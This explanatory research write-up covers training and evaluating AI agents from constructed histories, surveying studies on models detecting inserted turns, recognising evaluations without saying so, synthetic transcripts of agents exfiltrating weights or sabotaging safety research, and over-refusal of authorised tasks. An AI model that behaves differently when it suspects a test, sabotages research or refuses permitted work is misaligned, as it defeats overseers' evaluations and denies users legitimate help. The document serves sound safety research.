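To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues had four other models rewrite the inserted passages while keeping the same argument. For Opus 4.5, the change of style multiplied the odds of detection by about 4.7, which would raise a 20% chance of detection to about 54%. Arguing against the model's preference multiplied the odds by only 1.7.

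Resistance followed the opposite pattern. Arguing against the preference multiplied the odds of resistance by about 32, while the change of style made little or no difference. Disagreement influenced resistance most in all eight models. Style strongly affected detection in the three Claude models but had no effect on it in Gemini 3 Flash, so a trainer shouldn't assume the effect holds for every model.

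This is a problem for safety training because resistance to the history can look like caution. Suppose a written history builds towards deleting the folder, but the agent stops at step 40. It may have understood the danger, or it may have returned to its usual habits because the history had led it to a state it wouldn't have reached by itself. In the second case, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do after 39 steps of its own.

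Another test used 331 questions about power-seeking, deception and everyday ethics. Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the opposing reasoning, compared with 49% on the trivial questions, but its balanced accuracy at detecting insertions fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected, it treated the inserted passage as its own mistake or blamed a leading question, and it essentially never said that someone else had written the passage. Dangerous content therefore doesn't necessarily make an insertion easier to detect, but a trainer can't conclude from the absence of accusations that the history had no effect on the decision.

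### The 88% result and its missing control

Wang and colleagues also tested longer agent histories. They took 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent does something seriously wrong, such as copying a model's weights out of the company or sabotaging research. They cut each transcript shortly before a harmful step in its last quarter, had the model under test continue it, and then asked the model whether it had written the earlier messages.

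Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of these histories. That would be a serious problem for anyone using written histories, but the test has no control for false alarms. A proper control would use transcripts in which Opus 4.5 itself had behaved this badly, and the researchers note that these are hard to obtain. A model that disowned anything shameful would also score highly. If it also disowned 80% of its own bad transcripts, its balanced accuracy would be

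(0.88 + 0.20) / 2 = 54%

which is barely better than guessing.

The same uncertainty applies to good behaviour in these tests. GPT-5.2 did not continue the harmful conduct in about 94% of cases, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models may be better at returning to good behaviour or at recognising that the earlier actions were wrong, either of which would make them safer in real use. They may also be better at spotting inserted text or recognising a test, which would not make them safer.

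A control is easier to build for the disk-space task because the agent has done nothing terrible before step 40. The trainer can ask the same question about the model's own runs on ordinary cleanup tasks and compare the answers with those for the written histories.

### Success and hidden tags

The researchers could include such controls when the transcripts were harmless. They had six models produce coding runs, other agent tasks and ordinary chats, then asked each model which transcripts were its own. With the basic question, Opus 4.5 reached 80% balanced accuracy on the coding runs but only 52% on the chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% on the coding runs and 74% on the chats. A general ability to recognise one's own work would give more consistent results, so the models were probably relying on different cues in different kinds of transcript.

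One such cue was success. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had solved the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to remember the thinking behind a successful fix that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made. A model with this bias might deny producing the disk-space history partly because the disk is still too full. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing almost all the coding runs, including most of its own successful ones, so without the controls it would have seemed excellent at detecting histories it hadn't produced.

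Another cue came from a fault in Inspect, the testing framework, which had stored an identifier with each message from GPT-5.2. When the researchers reloaded those messages and sent them to another model, Inspect added the identifier to the end of each turn as a block of coded text inside a tag. Its viewer didn't display these tags, so a person reading the transcript there wouldn't have seen them. Opus 4.5 received the tags, and in one explanation it wrote that it wouldn't put hidden tracking data in its replies to users.

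Removing the tags changed Opus 4.5's answers on the chats by 24 percentage points. On the coding runs, the change was 8.5 points in the opposite direction, but that was only 4 of 47 runs and could easily be chance.

In the preference test, too, the explanations depended on where the text was inserted. When Opus 4.5 detected inserted reasoning, it cited the unusual format 97% of the time, mainly because the reasoning was visible in the reply. For inserted openings, it most often cited the style, or a claim to have experiences such as taste. For inserted earlier turns, it cited the style in 69% of cases and a contradiction with its later answer in 50%. The reasons the model gave may not be what led it to its answer.

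### When nobody asks

In most training episodes, nobody asks the agent whether it wrote its history, so Wang and colleagues ran another experiment with 198 conversations from public datasets. They replaced one assistant turn in some copies, left others unchanged, and gave the same 2,772 items to each of 14 models. This tests whether a model notices that one turn doesn't fit with the rest, rather than whether it recognises its own writing.

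When the researchers asked models for a suspicion score, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. But when they asked the models only to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering, and the models continued altered conversations about as often as unaltered ones.

In one conversation, about a Holocaust denier, the researchers replaced an assistant turn with a passage about a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 100% chance that somebody had inserted the passage when asked directly, but ignored it when asked to continue the conversation.

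So a trainer can't rely on the agent to object to a faulty history. The history may still work as a starting point if the agent doesn't object, but this result comes from mostly ordinary conversations with one changed turn. In a 39-step history, the agent has many more chances to notice a mismatch. Stronger content can also provoke a reaction. When Opus 4.5 continued the seriously harmful transcripts, it explicitly acknowledged in about 48% of cases that the earlier actions were wrong.

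The newest models in the study are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so its rates may not hold for later ones. The study mentions a similar continuation test that Kirk and colleagues have since developed. Anthropic reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 5 shows spoken signs of evaluation awareness significantly more often than earlier models and is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6. Neither result measures whether Sonnet 5 can tell that somebody else wrote its earlier turns.

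### Making simulated coding sessions more realistic

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) worked mainly on the first two failures. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants inside an AI company. AISI started with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the evaluator, plays the user and writes the results of the tested model's tool calls. Without enough guidance, the evaluator invented suspiciously convenient tools, wrote results that looked fake, or behaved unlike a real user.

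The researchers based their replacement on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They intercepted the requests it sends to Anthropic's servers and worked out which tools it offers the model, how it sequences its requests and how it manages a long context. They then gave the tested model a detailed system prompt and a fixed set of tools to match, so the evaluator no longer invented the tools. It still invented the tool results.

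To check the result, they compared it with real sessions in which AISI staff used Claude Code for their own work. Both the tasks and the environment in these sessions differed from those in the sabotage scenarios, so a direct comparison could not have separated the effects of the two. They therefore had a model summarise each real session as a task, and ran those tasks through the simulation. If a model could still tell the real sessions from the simulated ones, the difference probably came from the simulated environment.

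They then asked models to tell the sessions apart in two ways. In the pairwise comparison, the model read one transcript of each kind, in random order, and chose the one more likely to be a test. In the second method, they loaded a single session into the model's context as its own past and asked the model whether that session had been a test.

In the pairwise test on ordinary tasks, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 62%, and most models scored below 50%. On the sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the original Petri session more test-like 74% of the time. The new simulation also made the tested models less likely to mention that they were being tested.

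Models still distinguished the sabotage scenarios from real sessions with high accuracy, often because the situations were unusually sensitive. UK AISI calls this task-driven awareness and says it remains. Unprompted, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned that the scenario might be a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

Souly and colleagues argue that some of this suspicion may be unavoidable. A model might also wonder whether it was in a test if a company really asked it to change its own training, in which case its suspicion in the simulation doesn't make the simulation less accurate. This argument works only if such tasks would arouse as much suspicion in real use, which is hard to check for tasks that models don't yet do. The disk-space task has an advantage here because companies often ask for that kind of cleanup, and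 the trainer can keep the danger inside an ordinary-looking folder.

Petri's evaluator can also go back and start a new branch with a different approach when the tested model becomes suspicious. This makes the final branch look more convincing than the attempts as a whole. The researchers therefore reported some results for the last branch, for any branch and as an average over all branches. Trainers who keep only histories that arouse no suspicion should also record how many they rejected.

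### What a discriminator test can show

A discriminator is a model used to distinguish real sessions from constructed ones. It's most useful for finding faults and comparing two methods. If it repeatedly flags the constructed history and cites the same odd tool result, the trainer knows what to repair. If it rates one simulation as less test-like than another 74% of the time, that is good evidence of an improvement by that model's standards.

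As with the judge in OpenAI's test of simulated tools, a score near 50% shows only that one model, with one set of instructions, couldn't tell the sessions apart. On the harmless coding runs, Opus 4.6's balanced accuracy rose from 54% to 86% when Wang and colleagues explained how insertion works and listed signs to look for. The number of comparisons also matters, since a trainer would need about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 55%.

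A score well below 50% isn't a success either, because a discriminator that mistook the real session for the test 80% of the time would still have found a consistent difference. Which model produced the sessions can also affect the result. AISI's real sessions all came from Sonnet 4.5, while each judging model had produced its own simulated sessions, so for every judge except Sonnet 4.5, the two sets differed in author as well as environment.

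A discriminator also tests only for the property the trainer specifies. The 500 harmful transcripts had already passed a check for realism: Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether they looked realistic, and the software revised them until they passed. Opus 4.5 still classified 88% of them as not its own. Although the control is missing, this result suggests that a history can look like a plausible agent's work without looking like a particular model's own.

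The test also doesn't show whether the agent's behaviour changed. An agent might be able to identify a constructed history when asked but never think about it otherwise, or it might notice and say nothing. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 can often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. The trainer can check behaviour more directly by starting the same model from several of its own histories and several written ones, with the same facts and server, and comparing how often it deletes the folder. Equal rates could still result from two effects that cancel out, so the trainer should also read some of the runs.

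### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to clean the metadata so that identifiers, tool-call formats and message boundaries match those of an ordinary run. The trainer should check this by comparing the raw requests, since a transcript viewer may hide differences. The tags that Inspect added are good evidence that metadata can change whether a model claims a history. But the effect differed so much between datasets that removing one artefact doesn't guarantee a better match.

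It also makes sense to use the deployed agent's tools and request format. AISI's results support this, although the researchers changed the system prompt, tools and context management together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. If the disk-space agent will run in Codex, for example, its history should use Codex's tool names and output limits, and old messages should be shortened the way Codex shortens them.

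Real tool output mainly helps with the first failure. There is little direct evidence that it makes an agent less suspicious. In OpenAI's test of simulated tools, a judge found the results much more convincing when the simulator had the real code and other aids, but not all of those aids were real output. AISI's ordinary sessions came close to passing with tool results that a model had invented. The stronger reason to run the commands is that the agent can check their effects.

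Imitating the model's own style has the clearest experimental support. In the preference test's main results, the tested model had written the inserted passages itself, on instructions to argue for a particular choice, and Opus 4.5 still detected 9–35% of those that opposed its preference. Wang and colleagues then gave the model five of its ordinary answers to imitate as it wrote. Opus 4.5's detection rates for the three insertion places fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Sonnet 4.5's detection rate for inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance also fell, but by less.

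So even if the model being trained writes the reasoning, as the previous section suggested, it may also need to see examples of how it normally writes during a task. Asking another model to imitate it is less promising, because several models in the experiment with replaced turns found style imitations slightly more suspicious than other replacements. A stylistic mismatch can also distort training, because the model might learn to be careful only when the history doesn't sound like its own writing.

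Imitation can't correct a choice the model wouldn't have made, so the author may have to change the actions as well as the wording.

The best match is a prefix the model generated itself. Opus 4.5's zero false-alarm rate in the preference test supports this, but Opus 4.6 readily denied having produced its own coding runs, so even a genuine history may not pass every test. Ordinary episodes also rarely reach the right moment. A compromise is to write the first 30 steps, run them on the server, and let the current model take steps 31 to 39. The most recent actions and reasoning are then the model's own, and the trainer keeps only the runs that still reach the decision about the folder. A sharp change of style at step 31 could reveal where the written part ends, so that part should imitate the model too.

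## Training from a constructed state

A constructed state is useful for training only if the agent sometimes chooses well there and sometimes badly, and the scorer reliably scores the good choices higher. The usual method is to run the agent from the same state several times, compare the results, and train it to make the choices from the better runs more often.

### The training step

Many trainers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores several attempts at the same task and judges each against the group's average. From a constructed state, it works like this:

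1. Draw a state from the collection, such as the server at step 40 with its matching history.
2. Restore it G times, in separate sandboxes.
3. Let the current policy continue from each copy. This gives G branches.
4. Score each branch, which gives r_1 to r_G.
5. Calculate each branch's advantage, which is the distance of its score from the group's average, in standard deviations:

   A_i = (r_i − mean r) / std r

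6. Update the model so that its choices become more likely in branches with a positive advantage and less likely in branches with a negative one. Count only the tokens the model wrote after the starting point.

In practice, one update covers many groups. Liu and colleagues use 32 tasks with eight attempts each.

Suppose the trainer restores step 40 eight times, and a branch scores 1 if it handles the folder safely and 0 if it destroys the records. Seven branches are safe and one deletes the folder. The average score is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each safe branch gets an advantage of 0.38 and the deletion gets −2.65. The update pushes strongly against the deletion and slightly towards each safe choice.

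The advantage still applies to everything the model wrote in a branch. But a branch from step 40 may contain only five decisions, so a bad score penalizes far fewer steps that didn't contribute to it than it would in a complete episode.

### Why the history is left out

All eight branches share the same first 39 steps, so the differences between their scores are no evidence of whether step 12 was a good idea. The advantages in a group also add up to zero, so if the update included the shared history in every branch with equal weight, the increases and decreases in the probability of those steps would cancel.

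With unequal weights, the two branches' effects on the shared history wouldn't quite cancel. Liu and colleagues divide each branch's contribution by the number of tokens it trains on, so each token in a short branch counts for more. Deleting the folder takes one command and checking it takes several, so the deletion branch would have slightly more influence. The update would then make all 39 earlier steps a little less likely, including the sensible email to the owner.

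The update also excludes tool results after the starting point, as in ordinary agent training and in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which uses GRPO for agent safety.

SPROUT, the coding-agent system by Liu and colleagues, trains on inherited steps in one case. It begins each task with two attempts from the ordinary start, then branches from points within them. If both attempts fail, SPROUT trains the model on the whole trajectory of the first successful branch from each, including the steps the branch inherited. Rewarding those steps is reasonable because the model wrote them itself and they led to a working solution. With a synthetic history, the same rule would teach the model to produce steps that someone invented to lead it into danger.

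### When every branch gets the same score

If all eight branches are safe, or all eight delete the folder, every score equals the average and the standard deviation is zero. Liu and colleagues set the advantage to zero in this case, so the group has no effect on the model.

If the agent makes the wrong choice with probability q, the chance that a group contains both safe and unsafe branches is

1 − (1 − q)^G − q^G

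For an agent that errs 5% of the time, this is about 34% with 8 branches and 96% with 64.

| Error rate at the state | Mixed group, 8 branches | Mixed group, 64 branches |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% |

Training gets harder as the agent improves. A 1% chance of destroying the only copy of the customer records is still far too high, but at that rate, 92% of groups of eight runs would include no run that destroys them, and the agent would learn nothing from those groups.

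The trainer can instead split the 64 branches across eight similar states, running eight from each. This produces the same number of mistakes on average (3.2) and the same 96% chance that at least one group is mixed. It also gives the agent more varied practice, which is probably more useful than a large group if states are easy to make.

Training only at states where the agent is undecided also saves compute. Chai and colleagues sample eight actions at each candidate state and calculate the probability that two of them differ. They keep the state if this "action disagreement" is above 0.45. On MobileGym, the simulated phone, training on single actions at these states used about a fifth as many samples as training at every state. The success rate on new tasks was 48.8%, compared with 50.0% for training at every state.

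This filter would be risky for safety training. If the agent opens the old folder in seven samples and deletes it in one, the disagreement is 0.25 and the filter discards the state. If the agent opens the folder in four samples, emails the owner in three and deletes the folder in one, the disagreement is 0.68 and the filter keeps the state, but mainly because the samples are split between two safe actions. A safety trainer should select states by how often the agent makes a harmful choice and how much damage that choice would do.

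When every attempt fails, the trainer can supply a better first move. In SPROUT, the model reviews its failed attempts with test feedback, picks an earlier point, and writes a corrective turn to start each new branch. The trainer removes the review before the update, so the model learns to make the correction from the information it would normally have.

In an experiment that collected solutions without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 85.8% of tasks with these opening turns and 49.6% when SPROUT returned it to a checkpoint without an opening turn. If an agent always deletes the folder, the trainer could begin a few branches with a turn that lists the folder's contents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained on such branches no longer learns purely from its unaided choices.

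### How large a penalty

The scorer for the folder already checks both the records and the task. *RUBAS* (2026) scores complete trajectories on tool choice, tool arguments, the safety of the final response, and helpfulness.

A larger penalty for destroying the records has no effect when a group has only two outcomes, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the penalty. In the example above, a deletion gets −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 1,000.

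When there are three possible outcomes, a huge penalty for one can hide the difference between the other two. For example, four branches might finish the task safely and score 1, three might stop without trying and score 0, and one might destroy the records and receive the penalty.

| Penalty for destroying the records | Advantage for finishing | Advantage for stopping | Advantage for destroying |
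|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |
| −1,000 | 0.379 | 0.376 | −2.65 |

Training with the larger penalty encourages the agent to give up almost as much as it encourages it to finish the task. A moderate penalty discourages the deletion and also teaches the agent to finish the task.

### How far to let a branch run

Scoring one action per branch takes the least compute. With 64 branches, it takes 64 steps. Running every branch to the end takes 640 steps if each needs ten to finish, and 64 full episodes of about 50 steps would take about 3,200.

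As in the payment example, the longer run shows what the agent does after its first action. In the disk-space task, this includes whether it waits for the owner's answer, recovers from a failed attempt to move the folder, and finishes the cleanup another way.

Ending a branch early is safer after a bad outcome than after a good one. Once the agent has deleted the folder of records, the trainer can end the branch, unless the score also depends on whether the agent admits what it did. If the agent's first action is safe, it could still delete the folder later in the branch.

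Chai and colleagues lengthen the branches as the agent improves. They first train it on single actions at the states with high disagreement. Then they run each task four times from the beginning and use the success rate to decide what comes next:

| Success from the beginning | Training |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | One action at selected states |
| 25–75% | Run to the end from a late state, then from earlier ones as the agent improves |
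| Above 75% | Complete episodes from the beginning |

A safety trainer would have to count a run as a success only if the agent also behaved safely. Otherwise an agent that always frees the space by deleting the folder would have a high success rate and look ready for complete episodes.

### Training results on ordinary tasks

Chai and colleagues trained a small model based on Qwen3.5-4B to operate MobileGym and CUA-Gym-Hub's imitation web apps. The starting points for training came from successful runs by stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra for the web apps. The researchers tested the trained model from the ordinary start, without saved states or expert histories, on 128 phone tasks and 60 web tasks that it hadn't trained on.

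| Training | New tasks solved, MobileGym | New tasks solved, CUA-Gym-Hub |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Standard GRPO, complete episodes only | 47.7% | 45.8% |
| Imitating the stronger models' runs | 48.2% | 50.8% |
| The full method | 50.2% | 57.9% |

The full method also reduced environment interaction by 56–61% compared with standard GRPO. This reduction is measured in training rollout steps, so it presumably excludes the stronger models' runs. The improvement over standard GRPO is large on the web apps but only 2.5 percentage points on the phone.

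This is good evidence that practice from the middle of a task can help an agent that later starts at the beginning. But the later training used mostly complete episodes, whose share rose to 82% on MobileGym and 87% on CUA-Gym-Hub. The experiment therefore supports mixing the two kinds of start, but doesn't show that training only from the middle would work as well.

Liu and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 2,115 coding tasks. Each group contained two attempts from the beginning and six branches from points within those attempts. They compared this with standard GRPO on the same tasks, with all eight attempts starting from the beginning.

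| Training | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% | – |
| Standard GRPO | 74.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% | 3.77 hours |
| SPROUT | 84.3% | 40.7% | 64.0% | 2.28 hours |

SPROUT beat standard GRPO on all three benchmarks, but the benchmarks are small. It led by about 5 tasks out of 51, 8 out of 113, and 22 out of 89. Standard GRPO was a weak baseline on two of them, where it made the model worse. Some of SPROUT's gain may come from the corrective opening turns rather than starting mid-episode.

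Both studies measured task success, not safety, and an agent can pass every test yet delete something it shouldn't while doing the task. The learning problem also differs. These methods mostly help an agent that rarely succeeds to succeed more often, whereas the disk-space agent already chooses well 95% of the time and has to stop making a rare mistake.

### Learning the safe action at a risky point

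Two safety studies did train on fixed risky prefixes, though both taught the model from examples of safe actions instead of comparing scored branches.

In *SafeAgent*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write user requests and simulate the tools. An agent worked on each request until an evaluator, also GPT-4o, judged its next action unsafe. The history before that action became the risky prefix. The agent then received criticism of its action and tried again until the evaluator approved. The researchers trained four open-weight models to produce the approved action after the same prefix. Each example cost about $0.10 to generate.

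The researchers tested the models on 100 other risky prefixes, half derived from ToolEmu. On the ToolEmu half, the share of safe next actions rose from 20–36% to 58–78%, depending on the model. On the other half, it rose from 12–27% to 62–76%. The models also improved on kinds of risk that they had not been trained on, nearly as much as when those risks were included in training.

Those are large gains, but GPT-4o both approved the training actions and scored the test, and its agreement with human judges on safety was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The models may partly have learned to produce actions that GPT-4o rates highly. Zhou and colleagues ran complete episodes only to check whether the agent fulfilled the request. All four models did so more often after training, so they hadn't simply learned to stop, but the results don't show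 how often they caused harm along the way.

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji et al., 2026) studies malicious users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. Its method, ReDiR, leaves the agent's model unchanged and trains a small add-on. Before every action, the add-on condenses the whole history into eight vectors, which the model receives as extra input.

To get examples of safe behaviour, they showed the same model the harmful task stated openly and kept responses in which it refused and ended the session. They then trained the add-on to produce that refusal when the model saw the disguised version. The training set had just 36 risky prefixes, all from file-system tasks, and 20 harmless examples to preserve normal behaviour.

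ReDiR was tested on complete multi-turn attacks, including 295 tasks with eight kinds of tools that were absent from training. Across three models, it reduced the attacks' success rate from 41–63% to 0–7%. It caused no needless refusals in 50 harmless tasks, though a sample that small can't rule out a rate of about 6%. It helped much less when the malicious instructions were hidden in tool results, where the success rate for attacks on Qwen3.5-9B fell only from 20.7% to 13.1%.

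This is encouraging for training from prefixes, because a few dozen prefixes changed what happened in whole episodes. But ending the session is the right response to a malicious user. The administrator who wants more disk space is honest, so ending the session there would avoid the danger but fail the task.

### Harmless twins

An agent could do well at step 40 without learning anything about folders. If every episode that starts mid-task contains a danger, the agent can learn to stop whenever it sees signs of a mid-task start, such as an unfamiliar writing style in the history or a jump in the server's clock. New constructed states would probably contain the same signs, so the agent would pass tests built from them too. In real use, the agent writes its own history, so the signs are missing and it may no longer be cautious.

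The agent could also learn too broad a rule, such as never deleting old folders. Many current agents already refuse too often. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 families of four related tasks that vary in how risky the work looks and whether the agent is authorised to do it. GPT-5.5 acted safely in 99.5% of tasks that looked routine but were unauthorised, but completed only 28.7% of tasks that looked risky but were authorised.

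Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain most failures on risky-looking authorised tasks. Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of these tasks, while an "uncensored" version of the same model completed 90.2%. But the uncensored version was much less safe on the unauthorised tasks, with a safety score of 66.4% compared with 97.4% for the original.

A trainer can guard against both problems by giving each dangerous state a harmless twin. The twins have the same task, the same 39 steps and nearly the same server, and differ only in the fact that should decide the action:

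| | Dangerous state | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| Old folder | Customer database | The same database |
| Backup catalogue | No other copy | A copy at another site, which really exists |
| Good outcome | Move the folder, or ask and wait | Check the copy, then delete the folder |

Both twins start at step 40, so starting there no longer predicts danger. If the trainer uses them equally often, an agent that always deletes the folder or always refuses to will handle only half the episodes well. To do better, an agent has to check the catalogue.

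If the agent hasn't yet seen the catalogue, its context is identical in both twins, so the best next action in both is to check the catalogue. Scoring one action can teach the agent to check, but the branches have to run longer to teach it how to act on what it finds. The scorer should also give less credit to an agent that deletes the harmless folder without checking, because it didn't know the folder was harmless.

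The trainer has to avoid creating new clues to the danger. If every dangerous folder is larger than its harmless twin, the agent may learn to check the size instead of the catalogue. Names, dates and sizes should vary independently of the danger. Some mid-task starts should contain no serious decision, and training should also include complete episodes from the beginning, as in Chai and colleagues' work.

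Results on the AgentBoundary variants show that training can make an agent safer without making it refuse more. Yang and colleagues trained a small module that revises the agent's reasoning before each action, using what has happened so far. Across ten setups, it raised completion of the risky-looking authorised tasks by 18.2 percentage points on average, and safety on the unauthorised ones by 5.4 points. The variants are whole tasks rather than mid-episode states, so these results don't show that twins work in training from a constructed state.

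### Testing from an ordinary start

The decisive test is to give the trained agent whole tasks from the first instruction, with no constructed history, and count how often it does serious harm. The baseline should be a copy of the same model with a similar amount of training but no high-stakes states. Otherwise, the extra training alone might explain any improvement.

Harmful actions should be counted over whole episodes because training can change how often the agent reaches the dangerous moment as well as what it does there. Suppose the agent's error rate at the folder falls from 5% to 2.5%, but it now considers deleting old folders twice as often. Tests at step 40 would show the error rate halved, but the agent would destroy as many folders as before.

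The test requires many episodes for the same reason that ordinary training does. With the first section's invented numbers, the untrained agent destroys the records once in 40,000 episodes. To have an 80% chance of detecting that training halved this rate, the trainer would need about 1.8 million episodes from each model.

A more practical version uses tasks that lead to the dangerous decision more often. The trainer could fill a test server with old folders and leave few other ways to free space, so that perhaps one ordinary episode in five reaches it. The error rate per episode would then be 1%, and about 4,700 episodes from each model would be enough to detect a halving of that rate. The agent would still write every step of its own history. The result would show whether the model stays cautious without a constructed start, though it wouldn't give the error rate in real use. The trainer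 should also run matching harmless versions of these tasks and report how many each model completes.

We know of no study that has run this test after training an agent on constructed high-stakes states, though one may exist. OpenAI started episodes at the ordinary beginning when it trained with conflicting edits, so we can't answer the question from its results. Dai and colleagues came closest in their attack tests, where they trained on fixed prefixes and then counted harmful outcomes in complete episodes. To pass a comparable test with an honest user, an agent would have to avoid the harm and still finish the work.
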